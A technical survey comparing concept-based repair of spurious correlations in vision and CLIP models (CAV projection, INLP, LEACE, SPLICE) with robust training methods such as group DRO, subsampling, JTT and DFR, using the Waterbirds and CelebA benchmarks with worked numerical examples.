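# Concept-based repair of spurious reliance in vision and CLIP models, compared with robust training

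## Spurious cues, groups and worst-group accuracy

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed set. It learns to do this from labelled examples, which often contain patterns that predict the label but have nothing to do with it. Machine-learning researchers call these patterns spurious correlations. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the example of the tench, a fish. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most pictures of a tench also show the fisherman holding it, so a classifier can label them correctly by detecting the fisherman.

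A model that relies on a spurious cue can fail when the cue no longer matches the label. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them and a pneumonia detector that used hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays. The markers correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital, so they would not help diagnose a new patient elsewhere.

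There are two broad ways to repair such a model. One is to label which images follow the pattern and which break it, then give those that break it more influence in training. The other is to find where the model's internal representations encode the snow or the marker, and remove that information.

### Waterbirds and its four groups

Most of this research uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto landscapes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. They deliberately placed the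 other 5% of each class on the opposite background.

The background is the spurious attribute, a feature that correlates with the class in the training data but does not define it. A group is all images with the same class and the same value of the spurious attribute, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. A minority group is one that breaks the usual pairing and is rare in training. Waterbirds has two, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The counts below come from the dataset appendix of *Mind the GAP* (2024) and include CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces.

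| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
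| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

A classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever there is water in the picture would get 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. But it would get every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, would be 0%. Average accuracy can't reveal this because the 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images.

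On the test set, the same classifier would score exactly 50%, because Sagawa and colleagues split the test birds evenly between the two backgrounds to have enough images in the rare groups. They therefore compute average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, which raises the figure back to 95%. Average accuracy on Waterbirds computed this way measures performance on data with the same group proportions as the training set.

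They also balanced the validation set, the held-out images used to tune a method's settings. It has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a real validation set would usually be as skewed as the training data, which makes tuning for the worst group harder and noisier. Delzer and Bender argue that generous validation sets make repair methods look more robust than they would be in practice.

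### What ordinary training does

Real classifiers do look at the bird, at least somewhat. The usual way to train them is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the model parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n training images, yᵢ is its class, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on that image. All images have equal weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land together have 1.2% of the total weight.

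Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) this way on Waterbirds, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet. It reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% on the worst group. Oddly, the same network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Fitting those images did not help it classify new waterbirds on land.

Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the spurious correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues generated their own versions of Waterbirds and trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on each. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% with backgrounds split evenly, 73.8% with the usual 95% pairing, and 38.4% with no minority images. At the same 95% correlation, Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% with nominally the same method, and 63.7% after a wider search over training settings. Because ERM results vary this much between experiments,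 a repair method's gain means little unless the baseline comes from the same experiment.

### CelebA and the other benchmarks

In CelebA, the class is hair color (blond or not blond) and the spurious attribute is gender (recorded as male or female). The training set has 162,770 images. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026), which still uses both Waterbirds and CelebA to test current models, notes that women make up 94% of the blond training images. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, ERM reached 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

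The spurious cue in CelebA works differently from the one in Waterbirds, although both datasets are described in the same terms. In CelebA, gender is strong evidence in only one direction. Since 98% of the men are not blond, "male" is a strong reason to answer "not blond", which makes errors on blond men more likely. But about three quarters of the women are not blond either, so a classifier that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right on only 55% of the training images, while one that called nobody blond would be right on 85%. *Just Train Twice* (2021) also lists non-blond women as a minority group because they break the pairing of women with blond hair, but they are the largest group in the dataset. Under the definition above, a minority group must also be rare, so only blond men qualify.

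CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so each one changes the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. For an ERM model that scored 47.8% on this group, Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 3.7 points from sampling alone, so a lead of two or three points on CelebA's worst group may well be due to chance.

Three other datasets come up less often. MetaShift sorts everyday photographs of subjects such as cats and dogs by their surroundings, so that an animal can appear with one kind of furniture or scene in training and another in testing. ISIC is an archive of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches lie next to some benign lesions but no malignant ones, so a model can learn to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. CounterAnimal, which *SwordBench* (2026) describes, contains wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal, split by whether the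 background is common for that animal or uncommon, such as grass for a polar bear.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that every CLIP model it examined (CLIP is the image-and-text model described below) lost more than 5 points on CounterAnimal's uncommon backgrounds. For some models, though, isolating the animal from its surroundings hardly changed the loss. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar species. A smaller gap on CounterAnimal is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped using the background.

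### Features and the last layer

A repair could act on either of a classifier's two parts, the feature extractor or the last layer. The feature extractor, which is much larger, turns an image into a vector x, a list of numbers. The last layer is linear. For each class, it computes a score w·x + b, where w is the class's weight vector, b is a constant, and w·x is the dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results). The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

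A model can fail on waterbirds on land because its feature extractor never learned to represent the bird, or because it did but the last layer gives the background too much weight. The second explanation is the better one, at least on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the background of the test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for the model trained on the 95% dataset, and from 38.4% to 94% for the model trained without any minority images. A model trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%, so the first two models had captured nearly all the information about the bird. They also found that the scores for a full image are close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

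*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the last layer would rely on the background, when that layer is a linear classifier on top of fixed features. Training tends to keep weights small, either through an explicit penalty or as a side effect of the optimizer. A feature that varies a lot from image to image needs only a small weight to change the score, so training tends to favor it. If the background feature varies five times as much as the bird feature, it needs only a fifth of the weight to change the score by the same amount.

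They built a simulation with that ratio, in which the spurious feature matched the class 90% of the time. Given enough irrelevant noise features, ordinary training produced a model that classified most examples by the spurious feature and used the noise to fit the exceptions. This looks much like the behavior of the ResNet-50 that got all 56 training images right and then failed on new ones, though the simulation is much simpler than a deep network.

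### CLIP and zero-shot classification

The last layer of CLIP, a model from OpenAI, is built from words. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. One network turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length.

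The model trains on batches of N = 32,768 image–text pairs. It compares every image in a batch with every text using cosine similarity, the dot product of their vectors after scaling each to length one. Training raises the similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N combinations, so images and texts about the same thing end up close together in one shared space.

CLIP can act as a zero-shot classifier, meaning it needs no further training. One writes a short description for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", embeds the descriptions and the image, and picks the class whose description embedding is closest to the image embedding. Because each comparison is a dot product, the text embeddings act as the weight vectors w of an ordinary last layer. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any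 of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

A zero-shot classifier can still rely on the spurious cue. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) reports that a large zero-shot CLIP model, ViT-L/14, reaches 84.4% average accuracy on Waterbirds but only 45.3% on the worst group. The paper also measures how similar the class descriptions are to descriptions of the backgrounds. The landbird text was closer to land (0.75) than to water (0.66), while the waterbird text was closer to water (0.70) than to land (0.65). The 4,795 training images can't have caused these associations, because the zero-shot classifier never used them. CLIP learned the associations from its 400 million web images and captions, so rebalancing Waterbirds would not change them.

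### Concept directions and projection

If "water in the background" shows up in a model's vectors in a consistent way, there may be a direction in that space along which it varies: images with more of it lie further one way, images with less lie further the other. That is a concept direction. The usual recipe for finding one comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, who call the result a concept activation vector, or CAV. It takes four steps:

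1. Collect images that show the concept, say stripes, and a second set of random images. Kim and colleagues got results with as few as 30 concept images from a search engine.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the numbers at one chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of vectors apart.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the boundary between them, pointing towards the concept. This is the CAV.

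The method always returns a result, even if the "concept" is a random set of images. To filter out meaningless concepts, Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its measured influence on the class stays consistent.

A CAV for water fitted on the whole Waterbirds training set will separate birds as well as backgrounds, because nearly all the images with water also contain a waterbird. Delzer and Bender therefore fit the CAV within a single class, for instance by comparing landbirds on water with landbirds on land. They prefer a variant that skips the linear classifier and divides the covariance between the vectors and the concept label by the variance of the label. With a yes-or-no label, this equals the average vector with the concept minus the average vector without it. Both methods need minority images, of which there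 are 184 among the landbirds and 56 among the waterbirds. CLIP can avoid this requirement by using the embedding of a phrase that describes the background as the direction.

Once there is a direction v, scaled to length one, the simplest repair is projection. It replaces each vector x by

x − (v·x)v

When v has length one, v·x measures how far x extends along v, and the formula subtracts (v·x)v from x. The result has no component along v, because v·x − (v·x)(v·v) = 0. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then v·x = 2 and the result is (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is zero. Some versions then add back a fixed multiple of v, equal to the average of v·x among images without the cue, so that those images move as little as possible.

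For a linear last layer, projecting the image vector gives the same score as projecting the class weights, since w·(x − (v·x)v) equals (w − (w·v)v)·x. In CLIP, one can therefore edit only the text embeddings and leave the images alone. In the example, projection reduced the first entry of x from 2 to 0.8. If that entry described the bird, projection removed some information about the bird along with the information about the water.

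Robust training does not use any of these directions. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, and deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer on group-balanced data. In their basic form, both need group labels, which identify the group an image belongs to. Fitting a CAV within one class requires much the same information for at least some images, so concept-based repair does not necessarily reduce labelling work. To be worth using, it has to achieve better worst-group accuracy or match robust training with fewer labels.

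## Robust training with group labels and balanced data

Researchers usually compare a new repair method with group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks. Simpler methods have since matched or nearly matched its accuracy with less computation or fewer labels, so a concept-based repair should be compared with them too.

### Group DRO step by step

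Where ERM minimizes the average loss over all images, group DRO minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest one:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n_g training images in group g. Because each group has its own average, the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. If the largest group loss is low, the loss on any mixture of the four groups must also be low, because it is a weighted average of the group losses.

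An earlier algorithm picked the worst group outright at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm gives each group a weight q_g and shifts the weights gradually. With batches of images, a training step goes like this:

1. Compute each group's average loss and multiply its weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
2. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
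3. Update the model by gradient descent, multiplying each group's gradient by its new weight.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues set η to 0.1 in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). The table shows one update with that value, starting from equal weights and using made-up losses.

| Group | Loss | exp(0.1 × loss) | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
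| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 1.010 | 0.25 | 0.231 |
| Landbird on water | 1.0 | 1.105 | 0.25 | 0.253 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.0 | 1.221 | 0.25 | 0.280 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.3 | 1.030 | 0.25 | 0.236 |

A single update changes little, but updates compound. If the losses stayed the same for 20 steps, waterbirds on land would have 84% of the weight. In practice, the loss on these images falls as the model learns to classify them, and the weight moves to whichever group now has the highest loss. The extra computation adds less than 5% to the running time.

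Group DRO needs a group label for every training image (4,795 for Waterbirds and 162,770 for CelebA), but not at test time. It also needs images to upweight, so it can't help an empty group, and a group with only eight examples gives it little data to use.

### Why group DRO needs strong regularization

With ordinary training settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% under ERM to 76.9%, but accuracy on CelebA stayed at 41.1%, the same as under ERM. Group DRO is limited here because the network can fit every training image, as it did under ERM. Every group's loss is then close to zero, which leaves almost nothing to minimize. Each factor exp(η × loss) is also about 1, so the group weights stop changing.

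Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the network from fitting everything. One way was a much stronger ℓ2 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. The usual λ for a ResNet-50 is 0.0001, and they raised it to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other way was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. Worst-group test accuracy changed as follows:

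| Setting | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularization lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy. When a network can't fit every training image, its average loss is lowest if its errors fall in a small group. With the strong penalty, ERM classified only 35.7% of its worst group correctly even on the Waterbirds training set, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

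Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. Under the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group, waterbirds on land, and 1.0 for the largest, landbirds on land. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the smallest group's loss and 0.03 to the largest's. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

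After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, figures that later papers often quote. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA.

### Subsampling and reweighting by group

Group DRO adjusts its weights throughout training. Balancing the groups once and then training with ERM is simpler, and Idrissi and colleagues tested two ways to do this. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images of Waterbirds and 5,548 of CelebA. Reweighting keeps all the images but draws from each group equally often, so it draws each waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. Both methods need the same group labels as group DRO.

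Subsampling reached 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA. Reweighting reached 87.6% and 84.3%, and group DRO, run in the same study, reached 87.1% and 86.9%. Standard deviations over five runs were between 1.1 and 3.4 points, so these results don't establish a ranking. Subsampling was by far the fastest, with a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 minutes for group DRO.

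Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size for every method, and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. With this tuning, ERM reached a surprisingly high worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Balancing only the two classes, which needs no group labels for training, gave 86.1% and 82.9%. Much of the gain that other papers credit to a robust method may therefore come from using group-labelled validation images to choose the settings, which nearly all of these methods do.

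Subsampling and reweighting respond differently to regularization. If a linear classifier can separate the training images perfectly and trains long enough with no penalty, it converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Only the images closest to that boundary determine where it lies. Counting an image 62 times doesn't move it any closer, so reweighting leaves the boundary unchanged. Subsampling can move the boundary because it deletes images, probably including some that determined its position. Deep networks showed the same pattern. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization, worst-group accuracy, averaged over two image and two text datasets, fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling.

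Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example with a non-convex loss, the kind that neural networks have, in which no fixed weights give the group DRO solution. Their reweighted model reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, below group DRO on both. The difference was larger on MultiNLI, a text dataset where the spurious words occur in only a small part of the data. Idrissi and colleagues got 78.0% there with group DRO and 69.6% with reweighting.

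Still, it is odd that a network can do so well on Waterbirds after fine-tuning on 224 images. Idrissi and colleagues took this as a sign that either the benchmarks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the remaining data.

### Just Train Twice

Labelling the group of every training image is expensive. *Just Train Twice* proposes a method, JTT, that estimates which images to upweight. It first trains an ordinary ERM model for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data) and collects the training images that this model misclassifies. It then trains a second model on the full training set, with each misclassified image repeated many times. The idea is that a model stopped early has learned the easy background cue, so it should mostly misclassify images whose background doesn't match their label in the usual way.

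JTT reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. It uses group labels only on the validation set, to choose settings such as the number of epochs and repetitions. The number of epochs matters a good deal because a first model trained for too many fits nearly everything and leaves few errors to learn from. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 epochs worked well.

On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), the rarest group, but these made up only 19.1% of its errors. The reported group rates imply that more than half of the errors were waterbirds on water, which follow the usual pattern. The model probably misclassified them because waterbirds are the rarer class, at 23% of the training set. Without them, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so JTT corrects for the rare class as well as for the background.

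It matters little which images JTT repeats from each group. Swapping each misclassified image for a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, to 86.0%. So JTT works as a rough way to rebalance the groups. Its advantage over ERM depends on how well the ERM baseline is tuned. In the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, JTT reached 85.6% on Waterbirds, no better than their ERM model, and 75.6% on CelebA, 4.1 points worse than ERM.

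### Retraining only the last layer

In DFR, Kirichenko and colleagues train a network with ERM on the full, unbalanced training set, then keep the feature extractor fixed and replace the last layer with one fitted on a small group-balanced set. They take this set from the validation data, using every image of the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others. That gives 4 × 133 = 532 images for Waterbirds and 4 × 182 = 728 for CelebA.

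A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, so there are more weights to fit than images. Kirichenko and colleagues use an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. They also repeat the fit on ten different balanced subsets and average the results. They tune only the strength of the penalty.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. It needs group labels only for the validation set, which has 1,199 images in Waterbirds and 19,867 in CelebA. Unlike JTT, DFR uses validation images to help fit the last layer as well as to choose the settings.

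DFR works better when its balanced set comes from held-out images, particularly on CelebA. In a later comparison, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that DFR gets 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA when the balanced set comes from the training data instead. A likely reason for the lower accuracy is that the network has already fitted its training images, so their features are easier to separate than those of new images.

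### How much the features already contain

DFR can work only if the features learned by ERM contain enough information about the bird. The earlier test with grey backgrounds suggested that they do, and Kirichenko and colleagues found the same for handwritten digits in a harder test. They colored the digits so that color predicted the class in 99.5% of the training images. ERM scored 0% on the worst group, but retraining the network's last layer on balanced data raised this to 80.4%. A network trained on digits whose color had no link to the class scored 94.5%.

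Retraining the last layer doesn't always work well. In another set of experiments, each image had a simple digit in its top half and a photograph of a car or truck in its bottom half, and the network had to classify the vehicle. When each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle in the training images, the network couldn't classify the vehicle with high accuracy even after its last layer was retrained.

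Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether group DRO produces better features than ERM or just a better last layer. They trained networks with each method and then applied DFR to both. On Waterbirds, DFR raised ERM from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had a retrained last layer. Except on a satellite dataset where the test images came from later years than the training images, DFR also failed to improve the best group DRO models, evidently because their last layers were already nearly optimal.

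The theoretical analysis in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) seems to contradict this. In it, a two-layer network trained with ERM by gradient descent quickly learns the spurious feature, but its representation of the core feature (the one that defines the class) barely changes from initialization. However, a network for Waterbirds normally starts from ImageNet weights, which already represent birds well, so staying close to initialization does little harm.

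Izmailov and colleagues tested those initial weights on Waterbirds. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fitted only a last layer on balanced validation images, without using the Waterbirds training set. It reached 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the network was also trained on Waterbirds. For a larger network, ConvNext Large, the figures were 94% and 94.3%. Its pretraining data included many of the same kinds of bird. A ResNet-50 that started from random weights did poorly. They concluded that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of whether a method learns better features. CelebA is a somewhat better test, because training on it improved the features of every model they tried.

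### What this means for methods that edit features

The results are encouraging for feature editing in one respect. If the features already describe the bird, a repair only has to stop the classifier from using the background, without teaching the network anything new. The features also still encode the background, so an edit has something to remove. When Izmailov and colleagues trained a last layer to predict the background from an ERM model's features, its worst-group accuracy was 91.4%.

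DFR is also a demanding comparison for methods that project image vectors. Projecting the vectors before a linear last layer is equivalent to projecting the class weights, so the result is just another linear classifier on the original features. DFR can choose among all such classifiers, so with unlimited balanced data, no projection at that point in the network could beat it.

DFR has only 532 images for 2,048 features, which is far from that ideal, so a projection could do better. A projection requires estimating only one direction, and a description in words or a few example images might be enough for that. Edits to earlier layers have even more potential to outperform DFR, because the layers after them are nonlinear and the equivalence no longer holds.

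Many editing methods also retrain the classifier afterwards, which makes it hard to tell what the edit contributed. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, which needs no group labels for the training images. It splits each class into images whose features lie closer to their own class average and images whose features lie closer to another class's. It treats these as the majority and minority groups and weights them equally to estimate where the class average would be without the spurious correlation. It then rescales the features to pull images towards that average and trains a new classifier on balanced data.

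Li and colleagues report an average gain of about 20 points in worst-group accuracy over ERM. DFR gained 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA without editing any features, so a gain of that size over ERM isn't evidence that the edit worked. A useful test would compare a classifier retrained on the edited features with one retrained in the same way on the original features.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

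Newer methods have mostly reduced the number of labels that robust training needs, with smaller gains in accuracy. The strongest recent result with group labels on the training set is from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Its method, SCER, reached 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA.

SCER adds two terms to a worst-group loss like that of group DRO. For each class, it computes how the average feature vector differs between backgrounds, and penalizes the last layer for aligning with that difference. It also rewards the last layer for aligning with the difference between classes on the same background. The penalty uses much the same difference of averages as a concept direction, so robust training and concept-based repair now partly overlap.

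Park and colleagues list group DRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds, a figure they took from another benchmark with its own training protocol. SCER scores 12.6 points higher than that, but no better than the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for group DRO in 2019.

POTER, a method from Jo and colleagues, needs group labels only for validation images. It builds a reference set that favors the minority groups of the validation set, then weights each training image by how well it fits that set. It measures fit with optimal transport, which finds the least movement needed to turn one collection of points into another, and it matches images only within the same class. On Waterbirds, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.31 for landbirds on land. One ordinary training run with these weights gave 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA.

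Wrong class labels affect POTER much less than they affect group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss even when the loss comes from labelling errors. Randomly flipping 30% of the Waterbirds training labels lowered group DRO from 90.6% to 52.2% and POTER from 90.9% to 85.3%.

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) uses no group labels, even to choose settings. It clusters the training images by their features and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce new images for each cluster. It then generates extra training images, mainly for the rare clusters, and a balanced set for retraining the last layer, as in DFR. This gave 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA. The clusters act as pseudo-group labels, so SAGE replaces human annotation with large pretrained models.

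| Method | Group labels used to fit the model | Waterbirds | CelebA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, 2019 | Training set | 91.4% | 88.9% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Subsampling, 2021 | Training set | 89.1% | 85.6% | Idrissi and colleagues |
| Reweighting, 2021 | Training set | 87.6% | 84.3% | Idrissi and colleagues |
| JTT, 2021 | None, but validation labels for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | *Just Train Twice* |
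| DFR, 2022 | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| SCER, 2025 | Training set | 91.2% | 91.4% | Park and colleagues |
| POTER, 2026 | Validation set | 90.9% | 90.4% | Jo and colleagues |
| SAGE, 2026 | None, also for tuning | 89.5% | 85.7% | Luo and colleagues |

On Waterbirds, none of the three recent methods beats DFR's 92.9% from 2022. Jo and colleagues report the best Waterbirds result among methods that use only validation group labels, but the only version of DFR in their comparison is the weaker one, which retrains on training images. On CelebA, results have improved from 88.9% to 91.4%, but this gain is close to the sampling error, which is about 2 points on CelebA at this level of accuracy and about 1 point on Waterbirds.

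To match robust training on a ResNet-50, a concept-based method that uses group labels should reach about 91% to 93% on Waterbirds and 88% to 91% on CelebA. One that uses no group labels has to beat roughly 89% on Waterbirds and 86% on CelebA. These targets differ for other networks. Izmailov and colleagues got 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA from ConvNext Large using only ERM and DFR, so the choice of network can matter more than the choice of repair method.

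## Removing a concept direction that overlaps with the class

Most waterbirds appear on water, so a concept direction fitted to "water" usually encodes information about waterbirds too. Projecting it out also removes information about the class.

### How the overlap arises

Suppose a network represents each image by two numbers. The first is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. The class direction is (1, 0), and the ideal concept direction is (0, 1). Suppose the two classes are equally common and 87.5% of the images in each class show the bird on its usual background.

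A simple estimate of the concept direction is the average vector with water minus the average vector with land. Of the images with water, 87.5% show a waterbird and 12.5% a landbird, so their first number averages 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75. For land, it averages −0.75. The difference is (1.5, 2), or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length one. Projecting along this direction changes the class direction to

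(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

which has length 0.8. With a 95% pairing, the fitted direction would be (0.67, 0.74), and the class direction would keep only 0.74 of its length.

A retrained last layer can make up for the lost length with larger weights, so the −0.48 matters more. The projection reduces each image to one number, 0.8 × bird − 0.6 × background. This number is 1.4 for a waterbird on land but only 0.2 for a waterbird on water. For landbirds, it is −1.4 on water and −0.2 on land. The background still affects the prediction, but each background now counts against the class it usually appears with. With some noise in the features, most errors would fall on birds in their usual surroundings.

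This problem would not be visible in the training data. Among images with water, the remaining number averages 0.875 × 0.2 − 0.125 × 1.4 = 0, and it also averages zero among images with land. Its covariance with the background label is therefore zero, which is a common criterion for concept removal. On a balanced test set, the averages would be −0.6 for water and 0.6 for land.

Delzer and Bender avoid the overlap by fitting the direction within one class, so that the bird's contribution cancels out of the difference, but this requires minority images.

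### When one direction is not enough

A projection can also remove too little. Suppose two numbers encode the background, one for color and one for texture, and both are 1 for water and −1 for land. A linear classifier trained to recognize water might give them weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Projecting out the direction (0.8, 0.6) turns water's (1, 1) into (−0.12, 0.16) and land's (−1, −1) into (0.12, −0.16). The gap between water and land shrinks to about a seventh, but a new classifier with larger weights can still separate them perfectly.

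Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes leftover concept information in repeated rounds. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the direction of the classifier's weights, and repeats both steps until a new classifier can no longer predict the concept (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*). If the fitted directions overlap with the class, every round also removes some class information. In the example with one number for the bird and one for the background, two rounds in different directions would leave no information.

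Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) needs only one step. It looks for a matrix P that makes the covariance between the projected vectors Px and the concept label exactly zero. A linear classifier trained with a standard loss then does no better at predicting the concept than one that ignores the features. Many matrices meet this condition, so LEACE picks the one that moves the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance between Px and x. The solution has a closed form:

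1. Whiten the vectors, which means rescaling and rotating them so that every direction has variance one and no two directions correlate.
2. Project out the directions that covary with the concept label.
3. Undo the whitening.

For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE deletes a single direction, the difference between the average of the examples with the concept and the average of those without it. This solves the color-and-texture problem because the difference there is (1, 1), and removing it leaves nothing that separates water from land. It doesn't solve the overlap problem, because on skewed data that difference still points partly along the class direction.

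Choosing a projection that changes the embeddings less does not help much either. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections delete the same directions, a last layer retrained without a penalty makes the same predictions after both. In the two-number example, every projection that deletes (0.6, 0.8) leaves only a multiple of 0.8 × bird − 0.6 × background, and retraining can undo the scaling.

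Their method, SPLICE, deletes the same directions as LEACE but keeps the covariance between the features and the class label unchanged. It was later renamed SPLINCE, the name used in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026). By their theorem, this can help only if the last layer is kept fixed or retrained with a penalty. With a penalty, SPLICE had higher worst-group accuracy than LEACE on two text datasets when the concept and the class were strongly correlated.

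### Why a better concept classifier still overlaps

A difference of averages is a crude estimate, but even a trained classifier, or probe, may use the bird when the background alone is enough to predict the concept perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*.

The reason is that training favors wide margins, which also makes reweighting ineffective. Suppose the images with the least obvious backgrounds all follow the usual pairing of bird and background. Waterbirds on water are at (1, 1), landbirds on water at (−1, 2), landbirds on land at (−1, −1) and waterbirds on land at (1, −2). The direction (0, 1) separates water from land perfectly, and the closest images are at distance 1 from the boundary. Tilting the direction to (0.45, 0.89) increases that distance to 1.34 without changing the accuracy. Long training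 without a penalty converges to the tilted direction.

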